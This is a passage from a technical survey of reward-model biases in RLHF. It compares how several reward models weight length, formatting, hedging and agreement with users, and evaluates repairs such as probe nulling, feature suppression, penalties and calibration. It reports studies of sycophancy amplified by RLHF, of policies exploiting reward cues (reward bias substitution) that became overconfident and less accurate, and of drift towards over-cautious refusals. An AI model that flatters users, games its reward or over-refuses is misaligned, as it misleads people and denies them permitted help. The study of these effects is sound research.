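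The total for both cues is the same in either order, so an analyst can report it with more confidence than the individual shares. Averaging each cue's share over the possible orders gives its Shapley value, which is 1.04 for length and 1.96 for formatting. But this is only a convention for dividing the overlap, and it doesn't show which cue the models respond to. To find that out, the analyst needs pairs that differ in one cue at a time, such as a long and a short response that are both plain text.

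Cues can also overlap with quality. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface features that predict a dataset's labels, searched the six parts of RewardBench 2 without using a reward model. In the part called Focus, length and formatting accounted for nine of the ten features most typical of rejected responses, so a reward model that penalised both could do well there without judging the content. In the safety part, certain apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. Only the part on following precise instructions had no significant features among the 95 candidates. On pairs like those in Focus, removing length may reduce disagreement partly by removing information about quality, so the test also needs pairs in which length and quality are unrelated.

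### How five reward models weight the same cues

There is good evidence that current reward models weight surface cues differently. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models. Three, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, share a training recipe but not a base model. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), has the same Llama base as one of the Skywork models but a different recipe. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

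| | DeBERTa | AllenAI, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a concise correct solution | 49.5% | 81.2% | 75.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy with a padded correct solution | 83.7% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 30.6 |
| Agreement with a wrong user | 63.3% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 23.7% | 43.1% |
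| Agreement with a correct user | 60.2% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 95.9% | 84.0% |

In the length test, each model compared an incorrect solution to a maths problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with the same correct solution padded to nearly three times its length. DeBERTa was at chance when the lengths were similar and right 84% of the time when the correct solution was padded, so it mostly chose the longer text. The other four models were less accurate with the padded solution.

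How much padding changes a model's accuracy depends on the size of its original margins as well as the weight it gives to length. If the margins roughly follow a normal distribution and padding doesn't change their spread, the accuracies imply that padding raises DeBERTa's margin by about 1.0 standard deviation. It lowers AllenAI's by 0.7, Skywork's Qwen 8B model's by 0.5 and Skywork's Llama model's by 0.2. Padding would therefore add about 0.5 standard deviations to the gap between the two Llama-based models, AllenAI's and Skywork's. Padding makes the lengths in a pair differ by a factor of nearly three. Ordinary pairs usually differ by less, so the effect on them should be smaller.

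The sign of the length effect also depends on the test. In another experiment, the models scored 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts. Within a prompt, longer responses tended to get higher scores from DeBERTa and all three Skywork models, with average correlations of 0.07 to 0.17, and slightly lower scores from AllenAI's model (−0.06). The Skywork models score longer responses higher in chat but lower in maths. This is reasonable if longer chat responses usually contain more information, whereas padding adds none. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers, but it compared answers to different problems, and harder problems need longer solutions.

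Pairs of the five models can be compared to estimate roughly how much the base model and the training recipe each matter. Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models share a recipe but have different base models. They differ by 6 points in the accuracy they lose to padding and by 7 points in how often they agree with a wrong user. The two Llama-based models have different recipes, and they differ by 18 and 28 points on the same measures. For hedging, the difference is about 4 points in both pairs. The recipe therefore seems to matter more than the base model for length and agreement, but this rests on one pair of models for each comparison and one training run per model.

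The agreement figures include only questions that a model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. DeBERTa agreed with wrong users about as often as with correct ones. Its choice also changed in 40% of cases when the user suggested the right answer, so its 63% agreement with wrong users may partly reflect unstable choices. The Skywork models' agreement depended much more on whether the user was right.

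Hedging is a clear case of a cue that explains a conflict. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, each model scored two copies of a wrong answer that differed only in whether they were hedged. AllenAI's model scored the hedged copy higher 62.6% of the time, and Skywork's Llama model did so 8.3% of the time, so the two models must conflict on at least 54% of these pairs. On maths questions the rates were 5.6% and 0.7%, so the models conflict on at most 6.3% of pairs. The amount of disagreement hedging causes therefore varies greatly with the kind of question, and its share of the disagreement on ordinary responses is unknown.

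*One Bias After Another* also measured reward models' preference for the style of particular language models. It calculated each response's probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, so a preference for this style probably causes little disagreement. For text typical of Llama 2 7B, the correlation was +0.16 with DeBERTa's scores but −0.21 with those of Skywork's Llama model. These correlations are weak, and they pool responses to different prompts, so some of the effect may come from the prompts. Llama 2 is also old, and text that resembles its output may deserve a lower score.

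### Biases measured across several models

Other measurements show that reward models have biases but give less evidence about whether the models differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five cues on four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. Two of them are GRM models built on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, like the pair that disagreed about "love" and "freedom". For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs of rewritten responses, and the majority decided.

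The reward models chose the longer response 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. The models also preferred vague overviews to specific answers more often than people did. They chose responses formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but so did people, so a strong preference for a cue is not necessarily a mistake. In the training data, a response with a list won 65.5% of comparisons against one without. These results are averages over the four reward models, so they can't show whether, for example, the Llama-based GRM model weights length more heavily than the Gemma-based one.

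*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured rewards for agreeing with misconceptions, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three older reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

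The share was similar for all three reward models, which suggests a common bias. But the models may favour agreement on different prompts, so they could still conflict on many prompts. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as agreement. The paper acknowledges that the reward models may partly be responding to an encouraging style.

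The difference in average score is important because it predicts how a policy will change. If a share a of the policy's responses to a prompt agree with the user, reinforcement learning with a strong penalty β changes that share by approximately

a(1 − a) × (average score when agreeing − average score when correcting) / β

Two reward models that give this difference opposite signs would therefore push the same policy in opposite directions. As predicted, when n grew in best-of-n selection, agreement rose on prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

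### Disagreements with other causes

Some disagreements concern the content of an answer. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models rank words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones do, and rank words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. These differences, like the leanings towards "freedom" and "love", would remain after an analyst matched two responses for length, formatting and tone.

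Reward models also differ in what they know or can work out. On the maths pairs with solutions of similar length, Skywork's Llama model was right 75.2% of the time and its Qwen 8B model 84.9%, so they conflict on between 9.7% and about 40% of these pairs. Length can explain little of this. To test whether a conflict is about correctness, the analyst can cut both responses down to their final answers and score them again. If the models still conflict, they probably disagree about which answer is right.

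On other pairs neither answer is clearly better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* scores agreement among its annotators as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. The annotators leaned towards shorter responses overall, but on many individual pairs the majority vote is a poor guide to which reward model is right. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves.

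A conflict can also depend on the exact wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* generated its paraphrases by searching for reversals and targeting the words that most affect the score, so they can't show how common reversals are in ordinary text. To estimate that, an analyst can have a language model paraphrase both responses several times, without access to the scores, and average each reward model's margins over the paraphrases. If a conflict disappears in the average, it depended on the wording and probably needs no deeper explanation.

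The random seed may change how heavily a model weights a cue. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), language models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds differed moderately in their cognitive biases. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averages over the seeds were more reliable. If reward models behave similarly, a bias profile from a single training run, like those in *One Bias After Another*, may partly reflect chance.

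Retraining both models with new seeds shows how much of a gap is due to chance. The analyst calculates the gap between P and Q on each pair, does the same for the retrained models, and correlates the two sets of gaps. If the seeds' effects are independent, a correlation of 0.6 means about 60% of the variance in the gaps comes from lasting differences, such as the base model or the preference data. A cue that explained 45% of the variance could then account for up to three quarters of that 60%.

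### The missing test on different seeds

When two reward models differ only in their random seed, all their disagreements originate in chance, but a cue may still explain them. For example, one seed may have led to a large weight on length and the other to a small one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to test this by measuring the weights, removing the cue from both models and comparing the result with that of removing random directions.

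Research on other kinds of model suggests that such differences are likely. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, across a range of deep learning systems, one training procedure can produce models that have nearly equal test performance but generalise differently. The 100 copies of BERT are an example, since their reliance on shared words varied with the fine-tuning seed.

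Studies of reward models have each covered only part of this test. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that changing the seed changes how a reward model ranks new responses, but they did not trace disagreements between individual models to cues. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models weight cues differently, and it nulled several of those cues. However, its models differ in base model or training recipe, and it reports no comparison with random directions.

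The whole test may take the least work on a set of heads that share one frozen body, such as the ten that Banerjee and colleagues trained. A single length probe would serve all ten, because they share the same activations. Length's contribution to the margin could then differ between heads only through w·p, each head's weight on the probe's direction. Those heads may not have trained for long enough to be typical, so the analyst would also want several fully trained reward models. Five seeds would give ten pairs to compare. If removing length, formatting, hedging and agreement together resolved no more conflicts than the controls did, the disagreements between seeds would probably come from something other than these cues.

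## Removing a cue from a reward model

If length or formatting affects two reward models' scores by different amounts, a developer may want to remove that cue from both. The best repair depends on the cause. The head may put weight on a direction it should ignore, the body may mix the cue with quality in the features it passes to the head, or the preference data may favour the cue. To check the body, the developer can freeze it and fit a new head on pairs in which the cue and quality are unrelated. If the new head is accurate and its scores don't depend on the cue, the body needs no repair.

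| Repair | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nulling a probe | Head | A few hundred pairs that differ only in the cue |
| Refitting the head | Head | Thousands of labelled pairs in which cue and quality are unrelated |
| Suppressing dictionary features | Activations inside the body | Matched pairs, and a dictionary that fits the base model |
| Retraining with a penalty | Body and head | The preference data, a cue label for each pair and a full training run |
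| Averaging weights | Body and head | Several reward models with the same base, but no named cue |
| Relabelling or balancing | Preference data | A way to find the affected pairs, and a full training run |
| Calibrating scores | Scores only | A set of scored responses and a measurement of the cue in each |

Any of these repairs can overcorrect by penalizing the cue or by also removing the reward for real quality.

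### How nulling works

Nulling subtracts from an activation h its component along the cue's probe p, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The strength α is normally 1, which removes the whole component. To remove several cues, the analyst first makes their probes perpendicular to one another and then subtracts the component along each probe.

At the last layer, nulling amounts to changing the head:

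w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

The developer can calculate the new weights once, so scoring costs no more than before.

In the two-number example from the first section, response A has the activation (3, 1) and response B has (2, 4), with correctness first and length second. With a perfect length probe, p = (0, 1), nulling has these effects:

| α | B's activation | P's margin, A minus B | Q's margin, A minus B |
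|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4) | +0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| 1.5 | (2, −2) | +2.75 | +3.5 |

At α = 1 the models agree completely. At α = 1.5 both penalise length, but Q does so twice as heavily as P, so they can conflict again. If one response is one unit better and five units longer, P gives it a margin of +0.75 and Q gives it −0.5.

A badly built probe, such as the earlier (0.6, 0.8) probe that mixes correctness with length, weakens the reward for correctness even at α = 1. When two responses are equally long and one is more correct by one unit, both models originally score it higher by a margin of 2. Nulling this probe cuts the margin to 1.04 in P and 0.80 in Q.

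### Results for length

*One Bias After Another* nulled a length probe in its five reward models. The table compares each model before and after, starting with the padding test on maths solutions described earlier. In the best-of-64 tests, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model chose one.

| | DeBERTa | AllenAI, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B |
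|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of padding on accuracy (points) | +34.2 → +0.8 | −25.0 → −6.4 | −7.5 → −5.5 | −13.9 → −3.1 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 26.4% → 24.2% | 79.8% → 77.9% | 89.4% → 89.5% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Accuracy of the best of 64 maths answers | 32.8% → 36.4% | 71.5% → 71.3% | 68.3% → 68.5% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 65.8% → 65.7% |
| Win rate of chat answers chosen after nulling over those chosen before | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

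The four newer models overcorrect for length. Their developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the models now give correct solutions lower scores for being wordy. Nulling reduces both this penalty and DeBERTa's bonus because it removes the head's weight on the direction, whether that weight is positive or negative.

Removing the cue also shrinks the difference between AllenAI's model and Skywork's Llama model in the padding test from 18 points to 1.

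DeBERTa changed the most. The rank correlation between its scores and response length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. But its accuracy on the maths pairs fell to about 46% with or without padding, which is no better than guessing. The model had relied on little besides length, and nulling can't add an ability that a model lacks.

In the other four models, the correlation on RewardBench 2 rose slightly, most in AllenAI's (from 0.37 to 0.44). *One Bias After Another* interprets this as the removal of a penalty on length. That may be right, but these correlations pool responses to different prompts. Correlations within each prompt are better evidence. On the chat prompts, these moved towards zero in all five models, and their average size fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

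Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 5 points, but that margin is wide, since the five best models on the leaderboard are about 5 points apart. Mean best-of-64 accuracy in maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

Nulling a cue can make a reward model worse. It brought the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation with length from −0.06 to −0.01, but the model's choices got significantly worse, with a win rate of 46.2% according to a judge that adjusts for length. The probe for this test came from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt, which probably differ in substance too, so nulling it may have removed some information about quality.

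Removing one direction may also leave some of the cue behind. After removing a length direction, the researchers trained a new classifier to separate long responses from short ones. Its AUC was 0.51 for AllenAI's model, close to chance, but 0.77 for Skywork's smallest model. A head trained later could still learn to use the remaining length information.

### Nulling can create conflicts

Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 9 to 31 points. Nulling a hedging probe cut that loss to 2 points or less. The models still responded to hedging after the probe was nulled. They preferred the unhedged correct answer 55% to 77% of the time when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, compared with 13% to 61% when they had ranked them wrongly.

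The effect on disagreement is mixed. For two copies of a wrong answer, one of them hedged, the models preferred the hedged copy this often:

| | AllenAI, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Pairs on which they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlausibleQA, before | 62.6% | 8.3% | At least 54% |
| PlausibleQA, after | 76.6% | 76.0% | At most 47% |
| MMLU, before | 28.3% | 2.4% | At most 31% |
| MMLU, after | 80.4% | 47.1% | At least 33% |

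The last column follows from the two rates. Nulling must have reduced conflict on PlausibleQA and increased it on MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. Both models had penalized hedging on MMLU, and this shared bias made them agree more often. Without it, their remaining differences determine the ranking. Disagreement can therefore rise even when a repair works, and fall without the models becoming more accurate.

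### Choosing the strength

*One Bias After Another* varied α in only one experiment. It added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label that a reward model preferred predicted whether the model could identify the right answer. The rank correlations were as follows:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
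| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full nulling doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but removed most of it for the two Llama models. The Llama models' preference for confident labels already depended on whether they could answer the question, so the probe's direction carried useful information along with the bias. A developer should choose α separately for each model, using pairs that are not in the final test.

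### Why nulling fails on agreement

Agreeing with a user's suggested answer is helpful if the answer is right and a mistake if it is wrong. A probe fitted to agreeing and disagreeing responses gives a single direction for both cases.

Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 to a response's score for agreeing with the user. On one question, the model would otherwise score the right answer 1.0 above the wrong one, but the user suggests the wrong answer. The right answer's margin becomes −0.5, and the model chooses wrongly. On another question, the model would otherwise score the right answer 0.5 below the wrong one, but the user suggests the right answer. The margin becomes +1.0, and the model chooses correctly. Removing the effect of agreement would therefore correct the first choice but make the second one wrong.

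The actual results were often worse than this trade-off. Averaged over four sets of questions, AllenAI's model followed a wrong suggestion 52% of the time on questions it could answer unaided, and nulling reduced this only to 50%. On questions it had got wrong unaided, a right suggestion led it to the correct answer 82% of the time before nulling and 28% afterwards. For Skywork's larger Qwen model, nulling reduced the rate for wrong suggestions from 26% to 18% and the rate for right suggestions from 44% to 26%.

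A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so agreement with it isn't spurious here by the definition in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A good reward model would give the suggestion more weight when uncertain about the answer, and subtracting one fixed direction can't produce that behaviour. Changing α wouldn't help, because α scales the effect of right and wrong suggestions alike.

### Refitting only the head

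A developer can also freeze the body and learn new head weights from balanced preference pairs, instead of deleting a direction. If the longer response is better in exactly half the pairs, weight on length no longer lowers the loss, and the new head can keep the parts of the direction that carry information about quality. The developer computes each activation only once, and training the head then takes little time. As in the stitching test, the new head needs either many more pairs than it has weights or a penalty on changes from the old weights.

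The data have to be balanced. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on BERT embeddings, using questions on which the user had offered an opinion. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared mostly in preferred responses. When they varied this proportion in the test data, accuracy fell as low as 47%, slightly worse than random scoring. Adding a penalty for depending on the phrase raised the worst-case accuracy to 54%.

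The paper's own method splits each text's representation into variables that depend on the cue and variables that don't, then trains the reward network only on the second group. This reached 63% in the worst case. On shoe reviews in which colour or size stood in for sentiment, the same method reached 60%. A reward network trained on both groups of variables reached 55% and had nearly three times the measured bias. A new head trained on biased data will therefore use the cue again if the representation still contains it. The models are small, though, and a worst case of 63% is far from solving the problem.

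### Suppressing formatting features in the body

If earlier layers have already mixed a cue with other information, the developer has to intervene before the last layer. *SteerRM* does this for Markdown formatting, using public dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, spread equally over chat, reasoning, maths and code, and then removed the markup without changing the wording. For each dictionary feature, the researchers averaged its activation over the tokens of each answer and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They ranked features by the mean of this difference divided by its spread, which favours features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently. They kept the top ten across layers 0 to 9; in later layers, the dictionaries no longer reconstructed the reward models' activations well. Most of the 100 highest-ranked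 features were in layers 1 to 3.

When the reward model scores a response, the method encodes the activations at each affected layer, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer. This increases the compute needed for scoring by 10% to 15%.

The test was RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of right and wrong answers. On its easy split the right answer has the better formatting, on the normal split both have the same formatting, and on the hard split the wrong answer has the better formatting. These are averages over six Llama-based reward models:

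| | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| After | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on the hard split rose by 7.3 points, with gains of 3.4 to 10.3 points for individual models. Accuracy on the easy split fell, as expected, because formatting no longer helps as much there. The gap between the two splits only narrowed from 42 points to 30, so about 70% of the formatting effect remained. On a GRM reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on the hard split and hardly changed on the normal split.

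The method also worked on politeness in a small test of 200 pairs. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a change of about ten pairs.

The ablations, all on the Skywork model, show that the choice of features matters. With 50 matched pairs, accuracy on the hard split rose by only 0.8 points and overall accuracy fell by 3.9. The gain on the hard split was 1.4 points with 100 pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. Suppressing more features brought accuracy on the easy and hard splits closer together, and overall accuracy peaked at 30 features. Choosing features from RM-Bench's own responses raised the gain on the hard split to 13.2 points, but that test isn't independent, because the features and the score came from the same benchmark.

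*SteerRM* concludes that effective debiasing requires a sparse dictionary, based on a comparison with a cruder method. That method subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at every target layer, which lowers overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. It subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no Markdown. Nulling a direction subtracts only as much of it as each response contains, but *SteerRM* didn't test this. The reconstruction step also changes scores by itself, so a control that decodes the activations with every feature left in would be useful.

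Reward models with the same base can share a list of features. The researchers took the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in the other five:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8% → 75.9% | 47.5% → 56.1% | 69.5% → 67.3% |
| URM | 83.9% → 72.7% | 53.7% → 67.9% | 70.5% → 71.1% |
| AllenAI, from base Llama | 85.5% → 72.4% | 51.0% → 52.3% | 69.9% → 64.9% |
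| AllenAI, from instruction-tuned Llama | 90.7% → 75.9% | 43.8% → 52.0% | 70.1% → 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9% → 54.2% | 33.9% → 62.3% | 66.5% → 60.0% |

The features clearly affect all five models, although QRM and URM are weak evidence of transfer because their developers fine-tuned them from Skywork models. Overall accuracy fell in four of the five. Tulu 3 became more accurate on the hard split than on the easy one, so its preference for formatting had turned into a preference for plain text. With features chosen from its own activations, Tulu 3 gained 10.3 points on the hard split and 1.6 overall. Two reward models can represent formatting the same way but need different repairs because they use it differently.

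### Retraining with a penalty

Retraining can change how the body represents a cue. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a small classifier that tries to tell from Δh, the difference between two responses' final activations, which response has the cue. They alternate between training the classifier and training the reward model to make the classifier fail. For pair i with cue label cᵢ, the reward model's loss is

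preference loss + λ × (log q(cᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average over pairs j of log q(cⱼ | Δhᵢ))

Here q is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The term in brackets is large when the classifier predicts the pair's own label better than labels taken from random pairs. If Δh contained no information about which response is longer, no head could use length to choose between them.

In one test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to 40% of training pairs, placing it in the preferred response in 70% of those pairs. When the phrase appeared in the worse response at test time, an ordinary reward model was 82.6% accurate and the penalised one was 88.6% accurate. Penalising length at the same time reduced the latter's accuracy to 84.4%, so penalties for several cues can interfere. A fixed phrase is also much easier to target than agreement with a user's answer.

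When applied to length, the penalty had a modest effect at λ = 1, lowering the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench from 0.53 to 0.47. At λ = 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hard split but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy split, and accuracy on RewardBench dropped substantially. The penalty pushes the model towards having no information about length. If longer answers in the data are better on average, even a perfect reward model's choices would reveal something about length, so a strong enough penalty has to make the model less accurate. Training with the penalty took 67 minutes instead of 50 on eight processors.

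An information bottleneck is a more general penalty that compresses the whole activation and needs no named cue. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained sparse autoencoders on activations before and after such a bottleneck in reward models for safety. The spurious features disappeared, but the features relevant to safety also became weaker, and an ordinary reward model had a higher mean score on RewardBench than the best compressed one. Without a named cue, the penalty falls on information that is hard to compress, whether or not it is unwanted.

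### Averaging the weights of several models

Weight averaging also doesn't require the developer to name a cue. Ramé and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name WARM, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) mentions it among earlier remedies. The developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages each weight across them. This produces a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model, unlike with an ensemble. The models need the same architecture and should share a pretrained base, because otherwise the averaging would combine weights from unrelated neurons.

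The simplest case of averaging is several heads on one frozen body, where averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores. If three heads put weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 on length, the averaged head has a weight of 0.5. This removes the differences between seeds but keeps the weight that the models had in common. Averaging therefore suits disagreements that come from chance, but like an ensemble, it leaves shared biases in place. It is unlikely to overcorrect for a particular cue because it doesn't target one.

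### Repairing the preference data

When the labels favour a cue, even in a small share of the pairs, any later reward model trained on them may learn it again. Li and colleagues added a small number of pairs to a set of about 72,000 preference pairs. The two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, and the label favoured the formatted one. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training set and pairs with lists 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

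Leaving out the added pairs brought these rates to 49% and 52.5%, close to the ideal of 50%, but lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that simply removing biased examples harms the model. The size of the loss is hard to explain, because pairs with identical content contain no information about quality. Repeat runs would show whether it is due to chance. Their penalty gave similar formatting rates (51% and 52%) without removing any pairs, and accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench and fell by 5.3 points on the fourth.

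Relabelling keeps the pairs but changes which response is marked as preferred. The best evidence for it is the LMArena experiment by Movva and colleagues, in which flipping 1,000 labels largely repaired a reward model's judgement of unsafe requests. But flipping replaces one rule with its opposite, so flipping too many labels would teach the model to favour refusals of harmless requests. It is safer to have people judge the affected pairs again.

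Balancing a cue across the whole dataset isn't always enough to remove it from a reward model. In the Skywork data that Li and colleagues used for their length experiments, the preferred texts are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). An ordinary reward model trained on this data still gave longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score, though some of that may reflect quality or differences between prompts. An average over the dataset can hide opposite patterns in chat and maths, so the developer should balance length within each kind of prompt and among answers of similar quality.

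### Calibrating the scores

Calibration leaves the network alone and corrects its output. Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

score = quality + bias(length)

Length calibration estimates the bias at each length from the scores of responses of similar length, using a smooth curve that gives the nearest lengths the most weight. It then subtracts that bias from each response's score. Suppose responses of about 400 words average 3.0 and those of about 100 words average 1.0. A 400-word response that scored 1.5 higher than a 100-word one scores 0.5 lower after calibration.

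This is correct only if quality is unrelated to length on average. If 1.2 points of the longer responses' 2.0-point advantage in this example came from higher quality, the true margin would be +0.7, and calibration would have reversed a correct ranking.

Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average size of the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. When Huang and colleagues combined calibration with a fixed length penalty, accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points, though four models became slightly less accurate. Applying the same method to Markdown raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The method needs no labels and only a few hundred scored responses, and calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

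The fixed penalty, a common remedy, subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. Used alone, it left an average correlation of 0.21. Because reward models use different scales, the same penalty hardly affects one model and makes another prefer short answers. Unless the penalty is at least scaled to the typical size of each model's margins, it may itself create disagreement between two models.

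Calibration can overcorrect too. *One Bias After Another* applied it to the 64 chat responses per prompt from its best-of-n test. When all prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within each prompt it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the four models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. In maths, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

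The undetermined constant C(x) may explain this. Some prompts get both higher scores and longer responses, and a curve fitted to all prompts together attributes the difference in scores to length. If each prompt has several responses, the developer can subtract the prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths before fitting the curve, which should prevent this error.

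## Checking the repair when a language model is trained on it

Researchers usually judge a repaired reward model by how it scores a fixed set of responses. A policy trained on the repaired model will write responses outside that set, and training will still favour whatever raises the score. If length no longer raises the score, some other cue that tends to occur in short answers may become more common in the policy's responses instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

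### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To demonstrate it, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (here four) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For every 100 tokens in a response, they subtracted a penalty λ of 0, 4 or 8 from its score. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps with different seeds. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

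| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
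| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

TriviaQA questions require short, free-form factual answers, and the policy also output a probability that each answer was correct. At λ = 8, responses were 17% shorter than without a penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower and stated confidence was 4 points higher. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

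Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the cause is hedging. Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, and hedges take up tokens. *One Bias After Another* found that this reward model already scores hedged answers lower, so a length penalty adds to the reward for leaving hedges out.

The evidence for the harm is better than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points, and leaving out hedges doesn't explain why fewer answers are right. The team also didn't check whether the reward model gave the more confident answers higher scores, or whether the policy refused more questions.

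The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to reverse that. With four seeds, the changes in confidence and accuracy at λ = 4 were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm was clear at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than they had been before training, so a milder penalty might have avoided most of the harm. The experiment covers one reward model, one policy and one set of prompts, and training cut responses off at 256 tokens.

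A policy could also turn to cues other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that tested the same reward model on 17 properties of responses. The reward model favoured ten that a strong language model judged to be flaws, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. They also cite an earlier study of other models, in which policies trained with the same kind of length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals.

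### Two correlated cues

Removing one cue can increase a policy's use of another even if the reward model's weight on the other cue stays the same. Suppose a reward model adds up three properties of a response, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average:

score = 1 × length + 1 × confidence + 1 × correctness

Only correctness makes a response better. In the starting policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers contain more hedges. Length has a correlation of +0.3 with correctness, and confidence and correctness are unrelated.

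As before, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β). If the three properties follow a normal distribution, this shifts the average of each property by

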